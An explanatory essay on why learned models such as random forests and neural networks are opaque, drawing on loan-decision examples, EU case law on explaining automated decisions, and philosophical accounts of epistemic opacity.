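# Opacity of machine-learning systems: why learned models are black boxes, and whether they can be made understandable without losing performance

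## What does it mean to call a learned model a black box?

In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule for making predictions from recorded examples, instead of a person writing the rule. The result is a model, a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but have no usable account of what happens in between. This may be because the owner keeps the workings secret. It may also be because nobody can explain in usable terms how the model reaches its outputs, even with every number in it open to inspection, which is opacity in the strict sense.

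Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of €8,000. She earns €2,400 a month, has worked three years for the same employer and paid two bills late in the past year. These input variables are called features. The bank has records of several thousand earlier loans, including which borrowers repaid. In training, a learning program uses those records to build a decision tree, a branching sequence of questions about the features with a prediction at the end of every branch. Her path through the tree has two questions, whether she paid more than one bill late and whether the loan is more than three times her monthly income. Both answers are yes, which leads to an endpoint, called a leaf, where 120 of the 200 earlier borrowers defaulted. The tree therefore predicts default, and the bank refuses the loan. A loan officer can tell her why. If most borrowers on the neighbouring branch repaid, the officer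 can add that a loan of €7,000 would have been approved.

Suppose the bank now replaces the tree with a random forest of 500 trees, which will usually predict better on new cases. A forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the predictions of many smaller models. Its trees differ because the program grows each one from a different random draw of the records and features. If 310 trees predict that the same applicant will default and 190 predict repayment, the majority decides and the bank refuses again. The officer can print any of the 310 paths, and each is about as easy to follow as the old one. But some depend on the late bills, others on the years of employment, and others on some combination, and no single tree decided the outcome. The refusal would stand even if any 119 of those 310 trees were removed. The officer has a complete record of the decision but no obvious way to explain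 it to the applicant both briefly and accurately.

The city of Rotterdam used a model of this size to score welfare recipients for investigation. According to the web page *rotterdam risk scores*, the model passes 315 variables through 500 trees. The trees are boosted, meaning the learning program adds them one at a time, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs, whereas a random forest would count votes.

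A neural network is harder to understand than a forest, because even its smallest parts can't be read as questions. Its predecessor, Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs one if the sum passes a threshold and zero otherwise. Modern networks stack many such units in layers, with more complicated functions in place of the threshold, and training adjusts the weights. A forest is the cleaner case to study because each of its parts is easy to understand, so any opacity must come from how many parts there are and how they combine.

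### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or public agency deliberately conceals its algorithm. The second is lack of skill, since most of the people a program affects can't read its code even if it is public. The third comes from how learned models work at scale, which Burrell traced to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason. Disclosure remedies secrecy, and education or the help of an expert remedies lack of skill, but none of these removes the third kind of opacity, which affects even experts with full access. For this reason, the philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets the first two aside and considers only the opacity that skilled and knowledgeable people face.

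Secrecy alone is hard to overcome in practice. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to supply it. The agency argued that the information was a trade secret. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment the operator had used. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not given her enough information. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that decision, and the dispute went to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

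In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled first on the procedure for handling secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides, case by case, how much of it the affected person may see. National laws like Austria's, which generally denied people access when a business secret was at stake, cannot apply. The court also held that a company does not meet its duty to explain merely by communicating a complex formula or describing every step of the computation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the operations does not excuse the company from this duty. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

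This standard is awkward for the bank. The judges had in mind an explanation like the officer's remark about a €7,000 loan, and they ruled out anything like the printout of 500 paths. The judgment imposes a duty to explain but does not specify how the owner of a forest model should meet it.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) recounts that only Rotterdam handed over its model file, after a year of negotiation. The reporters got the training data by luck, because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts. The city had deployed the model in 2017 and dropped it in 2021, two years before the public had a full picture. With the data, the model and the code, Lighthouse Reports could question basic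 design choices, and it found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill. These results are a strong argument for disclosure. Yet the model file contains 500 trees and a rule for adding up their numbers, so the model remained opaque even after it was no longer secret.

Conversely, a model can be readable but secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers lenders whose models are short, readable lists of rules, which the lenders keep private because a competitor could copy them. Its method gives each refused applicant an accurate reason that reveals little of the model. If the real rule refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, a twenty-year-old may receive the reason "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". This is faithful by the paper's definition, since it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant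 meets, and everyone who fits the description would be refused. But it could mislead the applicant into believing that turning 21 would help. An account of how different data would have changed the decision, of the sort the Luxembourg judges mentioned, would show that age made no difference. Being readable, being secret and being truthfully explained are thus separate properties, and a model can have any of them while a person affected by it learns very little.

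### What there is to understand

If opacity is the lack of a usable account, we need to say what the account should explain. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three things they might mean by a transparent model. The tree and the forest fare differently on each.

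Simulatability is the strictest. A person must be able to take the inputs and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The bank's tree passes, but only because it is small. Lipton denied that trees are interpretable by nature, and thought a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noticed that "reasonable time" is ambiguous for trees, because the whole tree can be enormous while the path taken by any one case stays short. The forest has the same ambiguity. If each of its trees has 200 leaves and an applicant meets ten questions on the way down each one, a single decision takes 5,000 comparisons. At five seconds apiece, that is about seven hours' work, which is tedious but possible. The whole forest, however, contains 99,500 questions, too many for anyone to hold in mind. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020)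 makes the general point that simple rules, if there are enough of them, are as hard to understand as complicated ones. Creel also objects, rightly it seems, that tracing one input to one output is not understanding the model, because the path traced may happen to be an easy one.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. The tree meets this definition as long as its features mean something to the reader, because every question in it is a plain sentence. The forest meets it too, since each of its 99,500 questions is just as plain, which suggests that the definition is too weak for models with many parts. Lipton himself cautioned that the weights of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds the results, can look meaningful but depend on which other features are included. For example, the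 weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. The meaning of a question in a forest likewise depends on the questions before it, and the same question about income appears after hundreds of different earlier questions.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a single solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. The procedure for a tree takes only a few lines to describe. It tries the possible questions, keeps the one that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted, and repeats within each branch. The forest's procedure does this 500 times with random draws. Anyone who can follow the tree's procedure can follow the forest's, although a fresh set of draws will produce a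 somewhat different forest.

Later writers have not separated these senses very carefully. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* uses "algorithmic transparency" for understanding how the finished model produces its output. That is a different sense, and the forest easily meets it because its output comes from counting votes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable. That seems too simple, since a three-question tree over columns labelled only V1 to V20 is easy to work through even though none of its parts means anything. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen methods and calls them all "interpretable", but in three different senses. It classes decision trees mainly as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and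 nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the answer from the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent.

Creel divides the subject differently, by the level of the computing system that someone wants to know about. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with this data on this machine. She argues that one can have any of these without the others. All three are achievable for the bank's tree, because the diagram is the algorithm, the code is a handful of nested conditions, and a log of the run is a few lines long.

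For the forest, the most important distinction is one Creel makes in a footnote, between the algorithm that does the learning and the algorithm that is learned. The bank's engineers know the forest's learning algorithm completely. They also have structural transparency of a sort, since the code that sends an application down each tree and counts the votes is short and well understood. But they have no description of the learned algorithm shorter than the forest itself. Creel makes a similar point about neural networks, where a map of the components helps little because they are tiny, simple and extremely numerous.

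Run transparency matters because it exposes faults that no study of the model would reveal. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and defendants' risk scores based on counts of earlier arrests in places where police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct. A bank using the readable tree would be just as vulnerable to bad records as one using the forest.

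### Two ways out, and two kinds of cost

People respond to an opaque model in broadly two ways. One is to use an interpretable model instead, whose form is restricted so that a person can follow how it computes its predictions. Amsterdam did this when it built its own welfare-screening model, which Lighthouse Reports describes as an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model designed to be understandable, with 15 features. The other is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One well-known method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case and reports the few features that weigh most in that case.

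According to Billa and colleagues, an interpretable model guarantees that the explanation is the model's actual logic, while a post-hoc explanation is an approximation and may be wrong about how the model decided. Creel, who is friendlier to LIME than most critics and thinks it gives real partial knowledge, grants that the original system never builds the linear model LIME produces. Lipton observed that people, too, can be interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. They give reasons after the fact, but a different process may have produced the decision, as when an admissions office cites "leadership" to explain choices that follow race. Even an interpretable model's exact explanation can be too large for anyone to understand, as with a decision tree that has ten thousand leaves.

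Post-hoc explanation has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, so the model loses no performance. Performance here means how well a model predicts on data it was not trained on. Some authors call this "efficiency", which can be confused with the amount of computation a model needs. Billa and colleagues, for example, report an "interpretability tax" in which methods that search explicitly for a sparse model, one with few parts, take significantly longer to train. Longer training does not imply that the resulting model predicts worse.

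People disagree about whether a learned model can be made understandable to those who build it, use it and live with its decisions without predicting any worse. Many believe it can't, because they think accuracy comes from complexity and complexity makes a model hard to understand. If they are right, a bank has to choose between a random forest that predicts better and a decision tree whose reasoning people can follow. Billa and colleagues introduce black boxes as models that sacrifice insight for accuracy, but then cite a recent comparison as strong evidence against the trade-off.

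## Why can the people who built a model not say how it decides?

The engineers who build a learned model write the learning procedure and the measure of error themselves. The learning procedure sets what form the model can take and how the program adjusts it. The measure of error turns wrong predictions into a number, so that the program can compare models. For the bank's random forest, the engineers chose the number of trees and the formula for ranking possible questions, but they chose none of the 99,500 questions. The program derived those from the loan records, and the same code would have produced different questions from another bank's records.

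Creel's distinction between the algorithm that learns and the algorithm that is learned is clearest in genetic programming. A learning program assembles candidate programs from fragments, runs them all on some task, keeps those that do best, swaps and mutates their parts, and repeats the process. The programmer writes only the learning program. As Creel says, people can know what class of algorithm the resulting program belongs to without knowing which algorithm it is. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) also remark, in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, that it is hard to predict what a machine will learn from its data. Burrell thought that the code could be clear and the data comprehensible, and that the complexity came from how they interact.

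The fact that a model was learned from data, not written by hand, only partly explains why its makers can't say how it decides. Nobody wrote the bank's first decision tree either, and the loan officer could read it without trouble. The makers of a learned model start with no advantage over anyone else who has the file, but there must be another reason why reading the file so often fails to help them.

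### Size and interaction

Size alone explains less of this opacity than one might expect, although large neural networks, with billions of weights, are far bigger than the bank's forest. No one could recite all the weights of a linear model with 10,000 features, but anyone can look up a single weight and learn how much the score changes when that feature rises by one unit, whatever the values of the other 9,999.

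A model's decision can't be explained one feature at a time when its features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a bank has lent to 4,000 people, half of them salaried and half self-employed, and that half of each group repays monthly and half once a year. Salaried borrowers who repay monthly default 10% of the time, and so do self-employed borrowers who repay yearly, perhaps because their income arrives in lumps. The other two groups default 30% of the time. The overall default rate is then 20% for salaried and self-employed borrowers alike, and also 20% for both monthly and yearly repayment. Someone who examined the features separately would conclude that neither matters, but a model that uses them together can separate a 10% risk from a 30% risk. If a self-employed applicant asks how much her employment counted against her, the answer depends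 on how she plans to repay.

With 30 features, there are 435 pairs that might behave like this, and 4,060 triples. The Rotterdam welfare model had 315 variables, which makes 49,455 pairs and more than five million triples. Checking the triples at one a minute would take nearly ten years of nonstop work. Most of these combinations probably don't matter in a given model, but its makers can't tell which ones do without checking. A tree can also combine more than three features, since a path of ten questions can involve ten features at once.

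Creel separates the two causes in a similar way. One is size, which makes a long computation impractical to check by hand. The other, she argues, is that even someone who checked every step might not see how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

### Features that carry the same information

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose that in the bank's records every borrower's rent was exactly a quarter of their income. One formula caps loans at three times monthly income. Another caps them at twelve times monthly rent. A third adds one and a half times the income to six times the rent. All three give the same cap for every past borrower, and for the applicant who earns €2,400 and pays €600 in rent, that cap is €7,200. But the first formula bases the cap on income, the second on rent, and the third on both. Their results differ only for someone whose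 rent is not a quarter of their income. If the applicant's rent fell to €400, the caps would be €7,200, €4,800 and €6,000.

Each of these formulas is easy to read, so correlation doesn't by itself make a model opaque in the strict sense. But the engineers can't say why their model uses rent and not income, since nothing in the data favoured either. This is a small example of a more general problem, that many models can fit the same data equally well. Real features seldom match so exactly, and which one the model uses then depends on accidents in the records. A large model will often use both, along with a dozen others that carry much the same information. Its makers may then see a small weight on income and wrongly conclude that income hardly matters.

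### What training rewards

These difficulties would matter less if the parts of a model corresponded to ideas people already have, but training gives no reason why they should. Error is measured by counting wrong predictions, so a model that relies on combinations nobody has a word for scores just as well as one that uses a loan officer's concepts. Burrell illustrated this with two small systems, a recogniser of handwritten digits and a spam filter.

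The digit recogniser is a neural network that takes in the brightness of every pixel in a small image, passes these values through a layer of intermediate units, and ends in ten outputs, one for each digit. Each intermediate unit has a weight for every pixel, so anyone can draw its weights as a picture, with light and dark areas showing where ink raises or lowers the unit's response. People asked to explain how they read digits might say that an 8 has two closed loops and that a 7 has a bar across the top and a diagonal below it. The pictures that Burrell shows contain no loops, bars or diagonals, only blotches with no evident pattern.

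Looking at the weights is still worth something. It shows which areas of the image each unit responds to, and it would reveal, for instance, if the network took no notice of the corners. It also establishes that the network does not divide up the task as a person would. What it leaves unexplained is why this collection of blotches can tell a 3 from an 8, because each unit feeds into all ten outputs and has its effect only together with the others. Size is hardly the culprit here. A network with 400 pixels, 25 intermediate units and ten outputs has 10,250 weights, about a tenth as many as the bank's forest has questions, and it is harder to read than the forest. (Large networks add a further complication called superposition, in which one unit helps to represent several unrelated things.)

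The spam filter is much simpler. It ignores the order of the words in a message and gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word counts towards spam. It then adds up the weights of the words present and compares the total with a threshold, so no word's weight depends on any other word in the message. The heaviest words include "click" and "dollar", as most people would expect, but also "our" and "please". Burrell argued that people recognise spam by genre, such as the phishing message, the Nigerian advance-fee letter or the Viagra advertisement. The filter works with individual words and has nothing that corresponds to a genre. An engineer can see from the weights which words pushed a message over the threshold, and by how much, but not why "our" should be a sign of fraud.

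It is debatable whether the spam filter is opaque. An engineer with the list of weights can say what would happen to any message if the sender deleted "click", but nobody can do the equivalent for the digit recogniser by eye. The engineer still lacks a good reason for the weights. The nearest thing to one is that "our" helped to tell spam from the rest of the training messages once the program had taken the other words into account. This seems a milder problem than the one with the digits, so treating both examples as showing the same thing is a little misleading.

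Expertise in the subject doesn't make up for the missing concepts either. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering neural networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second, and all but about 100 must be discarded. The networks are faster than the older sorting procedures, but the physicists can't reconstruct the networks' decisions in terms of why one collision was interesting and another was not. Physicists have an exact vocabulary for collisions, but nothing in the training required the networks to use it.

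However, engineers can change what they reward. Garouani and colleagues review techniques that feed written rules into a neural network's training to guide or constrain what it learns. Human concepts are missing by default because the usual measure of error leaves them out, which doesn't show that an accurate model must lack them.

### The code around the model

A model also sits inside a larger program that prepares its inputs. If an applicant leaves the income box empty, some code has to fill in a number. If it fills in zero, the forest will treat her as having no income, and an engineer could read all 500 trees without finding the mistake. A different team may well have written that code several years earlier.

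Errors of this sort can survive in software that many experts use. In one of Creel's cases, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same quantity with two standard cosmology packages and got different results. While tracing the difference, they found coding errors, including errors in numerical integration that cosmologists had not known about. A scientist who used only one of the packages could have read every line of their own program and found nothing wrong. Climate models have a related weakness. Over the years, programmers add new components to them, along with patches known as kludges. These are hard to explain because they have no basis in theory and were written only to make the whole model run.

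Nobody can rule out such errors by testing every route through a program, because a program with just thirty yes-or-no branches in a row has more than a billion routes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes an argument by the philosophers Symons and Horner that ordinary statistics can't replace exhaustive testing, because software errors aren't distributed in a way that lets a sample represent the whole.

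Climate models and cosmology packages are mostly written by hand, so this cause of opacity is not unique to machine learning. Ordinary work, such as documenting the code and comparing independent programs, can reduce it, but not the opacity caused by interaction.

### Steps that no person can know

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulations, and they usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. This condition is weak enough that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the way books are bound is opaque to many of us. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, *essential* epistemic opacity, which applies when a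 person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, since "no human can examine and justify every element" of them.

Philosophers disagree about how different the two notions are. The encyclopedia's entry treats essential opacity as a separate kind, because no change of time or circumstances would remove it. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity in general comes in degrees. This view seems to fit learned models better, since a forest of five trees is easier to understand than a forest of 500 and no obvious line divides them.

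Others have applied the idea to machine learning. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* calls Burrell's third kind of opacity, which even experts face, a variant of Humphreys's. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to large language models, on the ground that neither users nor engineers can follow in real time the steps that lead to an output. But speed can't be what makes a system opaque. Humphreys had mentioned it, and Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards by reading the code and the logs.

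Length, like speed, does not seem to explain why a model is opaque. Suppose a payments company adds up a billion payments. At five seconds per addition, a person would need about 158 years to do this by hand. Nobody can survey the whole calculation, but anyone can say what the total represents, how much each payment contributed, and how the total would change if one payment were €10 larger. If every addition is a relevant element, the sum is essentially opaque by Humphreys's definition, so the definition misses whatever bothers people about the forest. If the individual additions are not relevant, the sum is not essentially opaque, but the definition then depends on what "relevant" means, which still has to be explained.

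Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, turns this difficulty into a dilemma for Humphreys. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, each is clearly relevant, but a scientist can know them all. If we divide it into single arithmetical operations, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart considers a repair by Durán and Formanek, who call a process opaque when people can't survey all the steps of its justification. He reads this as meaning that nobody can check its correctness by hand. The model for this is the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map, in which a computer had to show that more than 1,000 configurations have a certain property. The repair makes the definition clear, but it still counts the billion payments as opaque, so it captures why people can't *verify* a long computation and not why they fail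 to understand one.

Durán and Formanek also hold that people can be justified in trusting a computation because the method is reliable, even if they know nothing about how it works inside. Even if that is right, reliability doesn't explain how a model decides. A good record of predictions may justify the bank in relying on its forest, but the loan officer can't use that record to explain a decision to the applicant.

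In Beisbart's own argument, an imaginary scientist, Susan, knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable went above 1 at a certain step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, but still not know which of those values was the reason or what would have happened if one of them had been different. She has a complete list of the steps but doesn't know how they are connected. The bank's engineers, who could in principle print every path in the forest, are in a similar position.

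Simple steps don't guarantee that a process can be understood, either. The Game of Life is a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. A child can learn these rules, but Beisbart points out that it is very hard to understand how the outcomes arise from them. The billion additions are also a long run of trivial steps, but the sum has a short description that answers most questions about it. For many patterns in the Game of Life, the only known way to find out what happens is to carry out the steps. Length makes a process hard to understand only when there is no such shortcut. In a brief run on a small grid, the lack of one wouldn't matter, because a person could simply follow the squares.

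Humphreys's reply to his critics fits this reading. They imagined that mathematicians might one day solve a simulation's equations exactly, and he wrote that the opacity would then disappear. The computer would still have run through billions of steps that nobody had surveyed, but people would have a formula to use instead. This is a little awkward for his stronger notion of opacity, since an opacity that new mathematics can remove does not seem to follow from human nature.

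Beisbart concludes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is hard for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He restricts this claim to simulations, but extending it to learned models shows how the two differ. His example is a climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In principle, one could explain that figure by the computer's electronics or its individual calculations, but both explanations are far too detailed for anyone to know. People can know the explanation in terms of the model itself, which consists of a starting state of the oceans and atmosphere, the equations for how they change, and the assurance that the computer solved them properly. Beisbart still considers the simulation opaque because scientists may be unable to say how the figure would shift if they altered an equation. But they can explain the figure in terms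 of water and air, because people wrote the equations. Nobody wrote anything similar for the forest or the digit recogniser. The engineers have the calculations and the learning procedure that led to them, but no description in between that is about borrowers or the shapes of digits.

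## How much does following the individual trees of a forest reveal?

A loan officer can read any single tree in the bank's forest, so they could try to understand the whole forest by reading some of its trees. How much this reveals depends on how the program grows the trees and on what happens when it adds up their votes.

### Growing a forest

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, set out the standard procedure. For a bank with 4,000 loan records and 30 features, it goes like this:

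1. Draw 4,000 records at random from the 4,000, putting each one back before the next draw. Some records come up several times, and about a third never come up.
2. Put all the drawn records in one group. Pick a few features at random (one of Breiman's settings gives five when there are 30), try the possible questions about those features only, and keep the question that best separates borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid.
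3. Repeat step 2 within each of the two resulting groups, with a fresh random choice of features every time, until the groups are too small or too uniform to divide. Do not trim the tree afterwards.
4. Grow 500 trees in this way.
5. Send each new application down every tree, give each tree one vote, and let the majority decide.

If the output is a number, such as an expected loss, the program averages the trees' predictions. It can also test the forest without new data, because each tree's training sample leaves out about a third of the records. The program predicts each past borrower's outcome using only the trees trained without that borrower's record.

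A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. On a German data set of 1,000 credit cases, Breiman's forest of 100 trees misclassified 24.4% of new cases, while its individual trees misclassified 33.3% on average. The comparison is slightly unfair to single trees, because someone who wanted one tree to read would grow it from all the records and trim it.

### Why the trees have to differ

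A single tree is unstable, because changing a few of the training records can change its first question and everything below it. Statisticians measure this instability as variance, which is how widely the predictions for the same applicant would scatter if the bank retrained its model on many different samples of past borrowers.

Now take B trees, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the predictions of any two. The variance of their average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of trees, divided by B². Each tree paired with itself contributes σ², and there are B of these. Each pairing of two different trees contributes ρσ², and there are B(B − 1) of those. The total simplifies to the formula in *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021):

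ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.3 and B = 500, this comes to 0.3 + 0.0014, so the variance falls from 1 to about 0.30. Ten trees would reduce it to 0.37, and even a million could not bring it below 0.30. To reduce it further, the program has to lower the correlation. At ρ = 0.1, the same 500 trees would have a variance of about 0.10.

*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) interprets ρ as the share of a tree's variance that comes from the records the bank happened to collect. All the trees depend on the same records, so averaging can't remove that share. It removes only the part that comes from the program's random choices.

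This is why step 2 hides most of the features each time. If late bills were the best predictor and every tree could always use them, nearly every tree would start with late bills and the trees would make the same mistakes. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) links a forest's variance to the number of splits that two of its trees share, and random choices of features reduce that number. In Breiman's test on sonar readings with 60 features, letting the program choose among more than about four features per question did not make the individual trees stronger. It made them more alike, and the forest's error gradually rose.

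Limiting each question to a random selection of features makes the trees differ more, but it also increases systematic error, because a tree can't always use the best question. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, measured both effects in simulations comparing forests with bagging, which redraws the records but lets every question use any feature. In one simulation with moderate noise, random features cut the correlation between trees from 0.15 to 0.07 and halved the variance, from 1.06 to 0.53. But the squared systematic error rose from 0.66 to 1.13, which offset nearly all of that reduction. With little noise, bagging did better. Across all the simulations in this comparison, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.17 for forests and between 0.11 and 0.20 for bagging.

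The trees in a forest are made to differ, and if one tree could represent the others, there would be little point in growing more. Breiman's most extreme example is a simulated problem with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each of which carries very little information about the class. A forest that chose among ten random features at each question was wrong 3.0% of the time, while its individual trees were wrong 65% of the time. A tree picked to explain one of the forest's predictions would therefore predict the wrong class itself about two times in three.

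The trees in the bank's forest are presumably much better than that. The correlation in the formula also measures only how predictions vary from one training sample to another, so trees with a low correlation can still agree about most applicants, though often for different reasons.

### One applicant and three trees

Suppose a forest has three trees. The first predicts default for anyone who paid more than one bill late and wants to borrow more than three times their monthly income. The second predicts default for anyone who earns less than €2,500 a month and has spent less than five years with their employer. The third starts with the size of the loan. For loans above €10,000, it predicts default if the applicant earns less than €3,000, and for smaller loans, it predicts default if the applicant has spent less than two years with their employer. Otherwise, each tree predicts repayment.

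The woman who wants to borrow €8,000 earns €2,400, has been in her job for three years and paid two bills late. The first two trees predict default and the third predicts repayment, so the majority prediction is default and the bank refuses her the loan.

The officer can learn a fair amount from the paths. They show which facts the trees used, where the thresholds were, and that the applicant was close to two of them. The first tree would change its vote if she asked for €7,200, and the second would if she earned €2,500. Either change would get her the loan. The paths also show that the bank would refuse anyone who met all the conditions on the first two paths, whatever the third tree predicted.

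Suppose the officer tells her that €2,500 a month would have been enough. She finds a new job that pays €2,600 and applies again. The second tree now predicts repayment, but the third now predicts default because she has only just joined her employer. The first still predicts default because €8,000 is more than three times €2,600. The bank again refuses her by two votes to one. The officer's advice was correct only if nothing else changed, and the officer had least reason to check the third tree because it had predicted repayment on her first application.

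With 500 trees, the same problem is much worse. At 310 votes to 190, at least 61 trees have to switch before a majority predicts repayment, and any change that switches some of them may switch others the opposite way. No single path shows the net effect on the vote. The officer can find it in a fraction of a second by running the altered application through the forest, but that doesn't require being able to read the trees. Anyone allowed to submit applications to a secret model could do the same.

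Another idea is to join the paths from all the trees into one list of conditions, which *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) calls a direct reason. It is quick to compute and guarantees the prediction. In the paper's example, a forest uses four yes-or-no features to recognise a type of orchid. The direct reason for one plant includes all four features, so it only repeats the plant's description. The direct reason for another plant leaves out one feature.

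The bank's forest would probably do the same to an applicant. The 310 paths that end in default contain about 3,100 conditions, but many concern the same feature and merge into a range, such as an income between €2,380 and €2,410, which leaves at most 30 ranges. These would be correct, but probably so narrow that they amounted to a copy of her application. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) looks instead for a set of conditions that determines the votes of more than half the trees and would no longer do so if any condition were removed. However, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees an ensemble's decision is computationally hard, even when every tree is small.

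### A vote that is easy to describe

Voting does not by itself make a forest hard to understand. Suppose a bank uses a forest of 21 trees, and each tree checks for a different warning sign, such as a late bill or a recent change of job. The bank refuses anyone for whom a majority of the trees vote yes, that is, anyone with at least 11 of the signs.

This model can be written as a list of rules of the form "refuse if all of these signs are present", with no unnecessary signs in any rule. With only three signs, the list would have three rules, one for each pair. With 11 signs, six must be present, so the list has 462 rules, one for each way to choose six signs from 11. With 21 signs, 11 must be present, and the list has 352,716 rules, which would fill more than 7,000 pages at 50 rules to a page.

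Choosing different rules would not shorten the list. An applicant with exactly 11 signs matches only the rule naming those 11, since every other rule requires a sign she lacks. Without that rule, the list would wrongly accept her. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) gives the general result that the number of such indispensable rules is a lower bound on the size of any list of this form.

Yet the model is easy to understand. It refuses people who have at least 11 of the 21 signs, a rule simple enough to apply by hand. Reading the individual trees is also enough here, because each tree checks a single sign and always counts for one vote. Writing the model as rules takes 352,716 of them because the rule language has "and" and "or" but no way to count. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* gives a similar example with parity, which is whether an odd number of features are present. As a list of rules,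 parity grows exponentially with the number of features, but a certain kind of diagram can represent it at a size proportional to that number.

How hard a model is to describe therefore depends on the language of the description. (A short description isn't always enough, either. If a bank refused everyone with an odd number of warning signs, the policy would fit in one sentence, but whether removing a sign helped an applicant would depend on all the others.)

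The bank's real forest has a short description of the same type, since it refuses anyone for whom at least 251 of the 500 trees predict default. But each item it counts is the prediction of a tree with 199 questions, whereas each item in the checklist is a separate fact about the applicant. Most of the trees include a question about income, so a change in income can move hundreds of votes, some towards default and some towards repayment, and which ones move depends on the other features.

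A forest becomes hard to follow only when its trees are deep and share features. If each tree made only one split, and several split on income, their votes on income would still add up to a single step-shaped graph that could be drawn on paper. If the trees were deep but no two used the same feature, the forest would be a tally of small, separate decisions that a person could study one at a time. When deep trees share features, their votes can no longer be separated by feature or by tree.

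Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023) ran into the same difficulty when they tried to make forests smaller in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*. They represented a majority vote of n features with slightly fewer than n trees, each of moderate size. But the construction doesn't carry over to forests of larger trees, because a single tree that requires n trees of s nodes to agree may need on the order of sⁿ nodes, or about 320 billion for five trees of 200 nodes. For forests in general, they kept the trees to a moderate size only by allowing the smaller forest to make some errors. A single tree equivalent to the whole forest always exists, as Skwerer and Zhang (2014) point out in *Computing affine combinations, distances and correlations of recursive partition functions*, but it may be far too big to read.

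### Partial views of a forest

Breiman himself called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". People who work with forests mostly rely on summaries, each of which is useful for only some questions.

The share of the votes is the easiest thing to read from the forest. The applicant got 310 votes out of 500, or 62%, so the officer can see that the decision was fairly close, but not why. The share also isn't her risk of default. Suppose the program stops growing trees early, and in every tree she reaches a leaf where 60% of earlier borrowers defaulted. All 500 trees would then vote for default, giving a share of 100% when her risk is about 60%.

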